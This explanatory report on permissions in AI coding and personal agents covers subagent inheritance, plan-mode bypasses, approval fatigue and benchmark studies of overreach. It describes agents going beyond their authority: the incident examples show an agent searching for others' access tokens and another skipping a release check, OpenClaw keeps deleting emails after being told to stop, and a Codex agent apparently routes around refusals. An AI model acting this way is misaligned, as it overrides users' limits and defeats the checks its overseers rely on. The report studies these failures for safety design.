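"This agent may not edit" can mean two things. It can divide the work, so that a coordinating agent leaves editing to its subagents, or it can limit the whole task, so that no agent edits anything during planning. A subagent should inherit the second restriction but not the first. OpenCode used the same kind of rule for both, so no inheritance rule could suit everyone. A custom subagent that explicitly allows editing would satisfy users with a coordinating agent, but it would also let a planning agent make edits through a subagent again.

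According to OpenCode's October documentation, custom subagents can keep their own permissions. The documentation doesn't specify whether the planning agent's ban on edits also applies to the built-in general subagent, which can edit by default. A user can add a rule that stops the planning agent from starting that subagent.

Other coding agents have the same gap, which xAI's *Plan mode* lists as a caveat. The mode blocks the agent's editing tools until the user approves a plan, but it doesn't restrict subagents' edits in the same way, and shell commands can still write to files.

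*fix(permission): close plan-mode bypass via subagent and bash ask path* is a change to another agent that is meant to stop plan mode from being bypassed. A general-purpose subagent started during planning now gets the settings of an exploration subagent. The program also refuses commands with side effects instead of asking the user to approve them. This prevents a user from lifting the restriction with an accidental click, but a user who wants to make one change has to leave plan mode first.

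### Subagents with too little access

OpenCode also had the opposite problem. In some sessions, the subagent asked for permission to read a folder outside the project even though the user had already let the parent read it.

remorses's *fix(session): merge per-call tool rules into session permission* (2026) traced this to the order of two steps. OpenCode first created the subagent with the correct inherited rules. It then added rules to stop the subagent from using certain tools, but the program replaced the existing list instead of adding to it, so the permission for the folder disappeared. The fix was to merge the two lists, and OpenCode's developers accepted it on June 8, 2026.

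Another bug made OpenCode refuse when subagents tried to use MCP tools in their tool list, instead of asking for permission. In *fix(opencode): inherit MCP tool allow permissions in subagent sessions* (2026), ollikurki found that OpenCode passed down the parent's deny rules and its rules about outside folders, but not the allow rules that the MCP tools needed. On June 1, ollikurki proposed copying every allow rule with an underscore in its name, because OpenCode joins the names of the MCP server and the tool with an underscore. Under the defaults in OpenCode's October documentation, every agent starts with permission to use nearly all tools, so this refusal should no longer occur unless the user adds a rule that causes it.

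A missing permission is safer than an unwanted one, because the worst immediate result is usually an extra prompt or an unfinished task. But missing permissions also give users a reason to loosen their settings. Anthropic, for example, suggests that users who want to avoid prompts during a long workflow add the necessary tools to their allow rules beforehand. Such rules apply to the whole session, so a user who only wants one subagent to run a test command may end up allowing it for every agent.

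The same program can have both kinds of bug, as OpenCode did within a few months. Passing down only restrictions can leave a subagent unable to work, but letting the subagent's definition override them can defeat a restriction the user cares about. Copying everything from the parent avoids repeated prompts, but it lets a subagent that only needs to read one folder change many others.

### Approvals that users cannot see or withdraw

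Inheritance also depends on what the product recorded as the user's approval. In their 2026 walkthrough of five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner found that an agent had inferred approval from the user's request, without a separate prompt. They also found folder access that the user could not revoke in the app.

Inferring an approval can be sensible. A user who writes "summarize the report in my Downloads folder" has agreed to let the agent open that report, and a prompt would add little. But the request leaves open whether the agent may read the other files in the folder, and whether its access continues tomorrow. If the product turns the request into access to the whole folder, a subagent that inherits this access gets more than the user agreed to. The user also never saw a prompt, so they may not realize there is anything to withdraw.

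When users cannot revoke access, stopping a subagent does not help if the next one can use the same access. Even where users can withdraw an approval, they need to know how long it lasts, which can change between versions. In OpenCode's older documentation, answering "always" to a prompt lasted only until the end of the session. In the October 2026 version, the same answer saves a lasting rule for the project. A person who chooses "always" when an agent asks to run `git status --short` may now be allowing later `git status` commands from subagents that do not exist yet. Users can review and remove these saved approvals, but only if they know about them.

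## How do actions come to exceed what was approved?

Overreach, meaning an action beyond what the user's request and approvals covered, can happen without an attacker or a faulty program. It has several ordinary causes, and in most of these cases the software works as its makers intended.

### How an approval stretches

A rule written as a pattern can match commands the user didn't have in mind. Suppose an agent asks to run `git branch`, which lists the parallel versions of a project. The user answers "don't ask again", and the program saves a rule allowing every command that begins with `git branch`. That rule also matches `git branch -D old-design`, which deletes one of the versions.

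Agents tend to use permissions their task doesn't require. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of permitted tools and varied how many unnecessary ones each list contained. Unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of unnecessary tools, while the rate at which models made the calls the task required barely changed.

A saved approval can also permit later actions that the user didn't have in mind. In March, a user lets an assistant email a club's mailing list about a picnic and chooses "always allow". In June, the assistant finishes the draft minutes of a committee meeting and sends them to the same list. The program doesn't ask again because it saved only the operation and the address, not the purpose of the first email.

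A command can have effects that its text does not name, even if the user approved it word for word. For example, `git commit` records the current changes to a project, but many teams set up their projects to run other programs whenever someone commits, such as one that reformats the code. A user who approves the commit may then find changes in files that neither the prompt nor the agent mentioned.

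A tool can change after the user approves it. For example, a booking tool might have an operation called "check seats", which the user has set a rule to always allow. After an update, the operation also holds the seat for an hour and charges €5. Its name and inputs are the same, so the old rule still matches. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that no central authority verifies whether MCP tools' names and descriptions fully describe what the tools do.

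Subagents can also inherit the consent a user gave the host agent, though products limit this in different ways. For example, a user lets the host agent read a calendar to find a free weekend for a trip to Lisbon. The host agent then starts a subagent to write a packing list, and the subagent reads the calendar too. The user might not mind, but never considered whether the subagent should have access.

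A parent agent can also give a subagent an instruction that the user never gave. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a subagent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so "tasks look fully authorized". For example, a user might ask which hotels have free rooms, and the parent might tell a subagent to reserve one. The subagent could follow its instruction exactly and still do something the user did not ask for. Nothing in the subagent's own conversation would reveal the problem, so Anthropic also checks tasks when the parent delegates them.

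The parent may change the task without meaning to. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the release years of several books, including *The Calamity Club*. One parent agent assumed that this was a film and told its subagent to find "the most notable film or short film" with that title. In another case, a subagent couldn't open a page because of the website's policy against automated visitors. It didn't report this, and the parent kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. The experiments measured accuracy, not authorization, but agents can fail to pass on a spending limit or a website's refusal in the same way.

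*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent system, traces this weakness to the handoff, in which the parent describes the task in ordinary language and everything depends on the wording. The alternative is a typed contract, a fixed set of fields that the parent must fill in for each task. If the maximum price were a required field, software could detect that it was empty, though the number entered could still be wrong.

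### How often the software lets it happen

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested most of these routes in one version of Claude Code with one model setup. The agents worked on harmless tasks, with no hostile instructions planted for them to read. Each test had 19 or 20 valid runs.

Wang distinguishes a call outside the grant from an effect outside it. A grant G records who gave it, to which agent, in which session, for which tool and with what scope. A later call c is admissible if it fits the scope and comes from the same agent and session. Running the call in an environment σ has a set of effects E(c, σ), and the grant's text permits a set Perm_G(c). An approval has failed to hold if the software runs the call without asking again and at least one of these is true:

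- The call is not admissible under G.
- E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c), which means that the call has at least one effect the grant does not permit.

In the Lisbon trip, if a hotel subagent makes a call using an approval given to the host agent, the approval does not cover that call. If the host agent books the approved flight and the tool also signs the user up for a loyalty scheme, the approval covers the call but not the sign-up.

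| Test | What falls outside the grant | Runs that exceeded the approval |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent uses an approval given to its parent | The call | 18 of 19 |
| A later session uses a saved approval | The call | 20 of 20 |
| The agent switches to a tool the user has not approved | The call | 0 of 19 |
| A command fits an approved pattern but has an effect the pattern does not name | The effect | 20 of 20 |
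| A command approved word for word has side effects | The effect, except in one run | 9 of 20 |
| An approved command name now starts a different program | The effect | 20 of 20 |

Claude Code blocked every attempt to switch to an unapproved tool because it checks which tool the agent calls. When it applies a saved rule, it does not check which agent is calling, and it cannot determine from a command's text what the command will trigger.

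The side-effect test shows how little you can tell from a command's text about what it will do. In ten of the eleven runs without the side effect, the agent tried a narrower command than the one the user had approved, and Claude Code refused it because the wording did not match. The same exact-match rule allowed the approved command, which did too much.

Wang also checked whether the command description a user would see in the prompt named the file the command touched. In 2 of 20 runs, the description didn't name the file. This was an automatic word check, so it doesn't measure whether a person would have misunderstood.

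These rates depend heavily on how Wang reads an approval. The study assumes that an approval covers only the agent and session it was given in, unless the user's settings extend it. Wang calls this a stipulation and did not ask any users what they had meant. In the tests with a subagent and a later session, Claude Code worked as documented. Someone who thinks an approval given to an agent also covers its subagents would not count the 18 runs as failures.

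Wang also built each environment to have an effect to find. A rate of 20 out of 20 means that Claude Code has no check at that point, not that every approval in daily use leads to overreach. The test of saved approvals used a rule Wang had written into the settings beforehand, rather than one a user had approved in an earlier session. The runs were not fully independent, since each began with a summary of a previous session.

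The two tests that involve effects and had results of 20 out of 20 also overlap more with the side-effect test than the table suggests. In the pattern test, the agent ran an expected command, which started a program that did something the pattern did not mention. Wang acknowledges that this mechanism resembles the one behind the side effects. The agent never ran a surprising command that happened to match the pattern, like the deletion in the `git branch` example.

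### Why a stricter credential stops only some of it

Wang then built a credential that ties an approval to its circumstances by recording the user, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. A code is computed from these fields with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce it. Before a call runs, a program recomputes the code from the call's own details and checks whether it matches the original.

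Wang tested the check by replaying 118 recorded runs through it. It blocked all 18 runs in which a subagent had used its parent's approval and all 20 in which a later session had used a saved one. In six new live runs, three of each kind, it blocked every attempt. But the pattern test stayed at 20 out of 20, and the number of runs with side effects fell only from nine to eight.

A subagent has its own identifier, so its call doesn't match a credential issued to the main agent. A call from a later session doesn't match either, because the session identifier is different. In all but one of the side-effect runs, the user, agent, session, tool and command matched those on record, so the check correctly allowed the call. A program started by the command then caused the extra effect. The check blocked the other run because the agent had added a second, harmless command, so the text no longer matched.

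Wang suggests examining a project's existing scripts before the user approves a command, to find out what the command would set off. Recording the command in more detail would not help, because the command never changes. Comparing the project at approval with the project at execution would have missed every case in the study, because the cause was already present at approval.

A sandbox like the one in Codex would stop some of these effects, because its limits also apply to the programs that an approved command starts. But it would not prevent unwanted changes inside the permitted folders.

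The credential also has drawbacks. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the refusal. In the subagent runs, the user had asked for the delegation, but the credential could not reflect that. A separate credential for the subagent might solve this, but Wang did not test one. The prototype also kept its secret key in a file that the agent could in principle read.

### Overreach in ordinary use

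In Wang's tests the software applied an approval too broadly. Often, though, the agent itself goes too far with a request. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents and has published examples adapted from it:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
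- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.
- An agent that ran into a login error searched through settings and files for other access tokens it could use.
- A check stopped an agent from releasing new software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

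Anthropic separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not approve, such as borrowing a token meant for another task. An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action affects, for example because it thinks a shared resource is only for testing. Better information would prevent the honest mistake, but it may not stop overeager behaviour, because an agent may use a token even when it knows whose it is. Anthropic does not report how often either happens.

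In the best-known case, an agent deleted emails after its user had told it to wait. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the personal agent OpenClaw to archive old email. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to look through another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Yue told it twice to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

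The likely cause was compaction, in which the program replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model to work with at once. The contents of a large inbox filled the available space, and the summary apparently kept the task but left out the condition. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue had first tried the same instruction on a small test inbox and later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

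After compaction, an agent is like a subagent with a badly written task: it works from a shortened account of what the user wanted, which may leave out a limit. Yue's condition existed only as a sentence in the conversation. A rule that made the program show a prompt before every deletion would have survived the summary. OpenClaw later saved the condition in its memory file, which also survives compaction, but the condition is still an instruction the model has to follow.

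### Measuring overreach on harmless tasks

Several research groups have tried to measure how often agents exceed what was approved. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 44 documented cases and built 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. They ran four models in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. In 19.2% of these runs, the agent took an action that the user had not authorized. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, program and reasoning effort.

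Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an action that went beyond what was approved, so completion did not show that an agent had stayed within bounds. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference to how often they overreached. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to overreach more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions hidden in the agent's environment (17.6%). Defences that look only for attackers would therefore miss much of the problem.

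*SNARE* (2026) gives a very similar figure for coding agents, 19.51% of harmless tasks. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because these rates depend on how much the tasks tempt agents to overstep, and *SNARE*'s scenarios were written to bring out overeager behaviour.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a convenient but forbidden shortcut. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact details it needs, but it can also look into private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The most capable models took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs. Cao and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often overreach happens in ordinary use.

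In about 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the forbidden step was usually unnecessary. Models that completed more tasks also overstepped more, partly because a weak model does less. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in 2.9% of runs but completed only 27% of them.

Better models don't necessarily overreach more. Zhang, Li and colleagues found no link between how many tasks a model completed and how often it overreached, though their range was narrow because three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks. One of those three, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lowest overreach rate in the study.

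Whether an agent oversteps can depend more on the program around the model than on the model itself. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs, for *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asked for a folder to be tidied up, and three of the four agents deleted an old backup file that held the only copy of a database password. Across the whole set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues.

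The scenarios ran without a permission gate, so they measure what agents try to do rather than what would get past a user. The rates may also be somewhat high, because a human reviewer who rechecked a sample of 50 runs agreed with only 76% of the automatic findings of overreach.

Stating the limits in the request helps, but it is unclear by how much. In a set of 76 scenarios, one model in Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't spell out what the user had authorized, and never when it did. In a larger and more varied set, spelling this out made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points.

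Asking the user may help too. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Agents that ask questions may be generally more careful, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. The simulated user also answered every question and turned down every unauthorized proposal, which a busy person might not do.

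### When users want more than they asked for

Each of these studies has to distinguish what the user authorized from what they did not, and users might draw that line elsewhere. An assistant is useful in large part because it does things without being told. Agency law also allows a human agent to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the task.

*OverAct* counts any call beyond the literal request as overreach. If a user asks a banking agent to check a balance, the agent may make only the call that returns it. Fetching recent transactions as well is overreach, although some people would find them useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish the literal scope of a request from what a particular user would want and from what a law or company policy allows. They then had people judge 340 calls that went beyond the literal scope.

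| Request | Wanted | Neutral | Unwanted | Calls judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0% | 7% | 93% | 30 |
| Moderately specific | 8% | 13% | 79% | 105 |
| Vague | 16% | 20% | 64% | 205 |
| All | 12% | 17% | 71% | 340 |

More than a third of the extra calls on vague requests were welcome or at least unobjectionable, which gives the counter-view some support. But most were still unwanted, and none of the extra calls on precise requests were wanted. These judgments came from annotators reading invented requests, so the exact shares could differ for customers looking at their own bank accounts.

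The paper also offers a simple account of why agents do too much. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability θ that a call is needed. Leaving out a needed call costs c⁻, and making an unnecessary one costs c⁺. The expected cost of leaving the call out is θc⁻, and the expected cost of making it is (1 − θ)c⁺, so the agent should make the call if

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If leaving out a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should make any call with more than a 10% chance of being needed. On this account, vague requests lead to more extra calls because they make more tools look relevant. Zhang, Wan and colleagues present this as an interpretation, not as a description of what happens inside a model.

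It also suggests that the counter-view is unconvincing when a wrong guess could do serious harm. Looking up one more flight does the user almost no harm, so an agent can reasonably do it on a guess. Reading private records can do more harm, and deleting shared branches may be impossible to undo, so an agent should be nearly certain that the user would approve before doing either without asking. The judgments in *OverAct* concern access to data, so they are not evidence that users want unrequested deletions or payments.

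People sometimes accept extra actions when a prompt describes them. In Yan's experiment, people without a software background supervised a simulated agent, and one group wrote their own permission rules. In that group, 148 actions outside the original request went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under their rules.

Saying yes to a specific extra action authorizes it, provided the user understood what the prompt described. Some of the 133 approvals may have been deliberate decisions to let the agent do more. Others may have come from users who clicked yes without comparing the action with their original request. The count alone doesn't show how many approvals were of each kind.

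## Do people read permission prompts?

The people who approved extra actions in Yan's experiment were very unlikely to be tired, since the task had 18 actions and took about 15 minutes. A developer using a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Attention tends to decline over a long series of similar prompts, an effect researchers call approval fatigue.

### Phones, licence agreements and browsers

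Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the lists existed. Just 3% of the survey respondents could correctly answer three questions about what permissions allowed. But the lists did help a minority, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions.

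Habit seems to be part of why people accept prompts without reading them. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it.

Most browser warnings worked much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Chrome and Firefox to measure responses to more than 25 million security warnings. In the standard versions of the browsers, users overrode between 7% and 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They overrode 33% of Firefox's warnings about problems with a website's certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity. Only Chrome's certificate warnings did badly, and users overrode 70.2% of them.

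The successful warnings about malicious software and fake websites filled the whole page and were almost always right. Certificate warnings, by contrast, often appear for harmless websites that are badly set up. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered the user's exception by default. Chrome users overrode the most common certificate error more often than the error for an expired certificate (81.8% versus 57.4% of the time) and did so faster, which Akhawe and Felt regard as a sign of fatigue.

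An AI agent's permission prompts are more like Chrome's certificate warning, because they appear often and most of the commands they describe are harmless.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

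The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether people read prompts. Suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands. The table shows four ways the user might respond.

| The user | Safe commands refused | Dangerous commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every command correctly | 0 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
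| Catches every danger and turns down some safe commands | 20 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 97% |
| Misses every danger and turns down some safe commands | 30 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 97% |

The last two users have the same approval rate, but one is fully protected and the other has no protection at all. In general, let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous commands the user refuses, and f the share of safe commands the user refuses. Then

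approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f.

If d is 1%, a user who catches every dangerous command has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a user who catches none. A few refusals of safe commands, perhaps because the user prefers a different method, can hide that difference.

Automated reviewers have high approval rates too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed permission to go beyond the sandbox, and the model that reviewed them approved 713, or 99%. Fatigue can't explain that rate, because models don't get tired.

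In March 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less attentive, but the models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which is better evidence that people read some requests more carefully than others. A plan describes the work the agent intends to do in terms the user can compare with the original request. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as wanting a simpler design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone. Still, it shows that users are willing to say no when asked about a choice they care about.

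### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

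Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, which lets readers calculate the full comparison.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
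| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show that command. If faster clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

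Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

The testers may have been less careful than people are in their own work. The code wasn't theirs, they had no files to lose, and the dangerous command could never run. Akhawe and Felt discuss an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. The testers may have thought the same way.

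Other features of the study could have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the harmful command was meant to be obvious. In real projects, a harmful command can look just like a routine one.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making its own reviewer the default. The comparison leaves out how often the testers and the reviewer stopped safe commands during these sessions, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had reported a false alarm rate of 0.4% in March, but that figure came from its own employees' use of Claude Code.

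The study also compares the reviewer with an average tester, and some users are much more careful than that. In March, Anthropic wrote that automated review was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that people can't safely approve a prompt every few steps, but noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

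These objections make the exact figures uncertain, but they probably don't reverse the result. The testers would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the reviewer.

Anthropic also studied real work, where people had something to lose. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs, which could explain part of the difference.

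### Users who turn the prompts off

Many people set up their tools so that they rarely see a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so broad rules are either about half of the total or nearly all of it.

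Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate doesn't include users while they are bypassing prompts, because they have none to answer.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour among Codex users. Its default mode stops for routine network requests and simple scripts, which makes long background tasks difficult. Frustrated users then switch to full access, where the environment enforces no limits. A strict permission system can therefore protect some people less than a looser one they would have left on.

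*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents some of the consequences. It covers 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026 and involving 13 agent programs. Of these reports, 158 were cases of confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. The paper excludes cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

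Agents had overwritten source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. In 40% of the harmful cases and attacks whose outcome was known, at least some of the damage was permanent.

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that didn't give enough information to judge the action. A few reports fall into both groups.

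Faults in the models and in the programs around them were more common, contributing to 168 and 218 reports respectively. In one case, they combined with a user's decision to turn off deletion protection in the coding program Cursor so that an agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, or how much more often it happens when prompts are off, because people are more likely to post about a lost project than about a session where nothing went wrong. They do show that real losses have involved both skipped prompts and unhelpful ones.

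### When reading is not enough

Reading more carefully would not solve the problem described in the 31 reports of uninformative prompts. A user could read a prompt for `python3 setup.py` or `npm test` three times and still not know what the command would do.

Longer commands have the opposite problem. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which rewrites files in place. Someone could understand the whole script, correctly decide that it was safe, and still give the agent lasting permission to rewrite other files.

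Developers can also miss problems when they try to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly wrong, and sometimes hiding a defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The study concerns finished work, not permission prompts, but a person who reads a command can misjudge it in the same way.

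### How developers describe their own habits

For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 18 software practitioners gave interviews about how they use AI agents, and 115 others answered a survey. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

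These groups overlap because people handle different requests differently, and their answers suggest they ration their attention sensibly. More than three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who stopped a clearly dangerous command. The two studies involved different people, and developers may well be more careful with their own projects. But people tend to overestimate their diligence, and Salerno and colleagues think more respondents had probably become less careful than admitted it. Their sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions.

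The interviews help explain why attention fades. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that answering a prompt every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third described approving requests while rushing to deliver something.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If a system learns from past answers when to stop prompting, it could treat a tired user's forty approvals of the same kind of command as a sign that the user is happy with such commands, when the user only wanted the prompts to go away.

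### What does "no" stop?

An agent may keep pursuing the same result after a user refuses a prompt. One developer in the interviews was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The developer believed it had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limit they were meant to enforce.

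An agent that looks for another way to do a task after a refusal is often doing what its user wants. In the OpenAI sample, the automated reviewer refused seven actions. Codex continued by a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three. If every refusal ended the task, people would have even more reason to approve each prompt.

A user's "no" can mean at least two things. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding anything that requires the password. After the first kind of refusal, the agent may look for the password somewhere else, but after the second it should give up on that approach. A prompt with only one "no" button doesn't let the user say which they mean.

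The same confusion could arise in the Lisbon trip. Suppose the flight subagent asks to send a copy of the user's passport to a travel agency, and the user refuses. The subagent might then type the passport number into the agency's web form, although the user didn't want the agency to have any passport details. The hotel subagent may not know about the refusal, so it could ask the same question or find an agency that its permissions already cover.

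### An unread approval, inherited

A careless approval can do more harm when subagents inherit it. In Claude Code, "don't ask again" also covers subagents that don't exist yet, as do broad rules for Python and other languages. Auto mode suspends those broad rules so that its reviewer can see the commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Asking separately for every subagent would create a different problem by multiplying the prompts. If a host agent starts 20 subagents and each needs three approvals, the user gets 60 prompts. Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands before they had seen that many. The user has probably also seen little of the work behind each request. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what subagents are doing or what instructions they are following.

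*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that more prompts can make an agent less safe. The testers' results allow a rough illustration. The chance that a user stops a dangerous command is the chance that the program asks about it times the chance that the user then refuses. If a program asks about everything, the refusal rate for dangerous commands may fall to 5% in a long session, so the user would stop 5% of them. A program that asks rarely might keep that rate at 17%. It would then do better as long as it asked about more than 29% of the dangerous commands, because 0.29 × 17% is about 5%. But even if it asked about all of them, the user would stop only 17%, so reducing the number of prompts can't solve the problem by itself.

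Fatigue also affects what an approval can reasonably be taken to mean. Under agency law's standard of reasonable interpretation, an assistant who knows that a client signs every page without reading could not treat the sixtieth signature as agreement to an unusual term. Software often has similar evidence, such as fifty quick approvals in a row, and could be designed not to treat the next one as lasting permission for every subagent.

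A plan or budget that the user has discussed is a better basis for inheritance, since people seem to examine plans and often reject them. If a user lowers the limit for the Lisbon trip from €1,100 to €900, they have clearly read it, and it makes sense for both subagents to work within the new limit. But a user who approves thirty calls to the booking tool may not notice that one of them is for a €1,200 room.

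## Would better-designed requests help?

Users approve most dangerous commands but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so the form of the request may matter as much as the user's diligence. Designers can replace action-by-action prompts in at least five ways, and the table applies each to the trip to Lisbon.

| Design | What the user decides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Whether to take these flights and this hotel for at most €900 | Bookings that match the plan go ahead without a prompt |
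| Approving consequences | Whether a travel agency may end up with the user's passport details | The agent still asks about each important action, but the prompt describes its overall effect |
| Standing rules | Whether the agent may spend money at all, must ask first, or never may | The rule applies to every later purchase |
| Reuse within bounds | Whether this airline may receive the user's name and date of birth | The agent may send the same details there again, but a new recipient needs a new approval |
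| Prediction | Nothing, unless the program is unsure | A model gives the answer it expects from the user |

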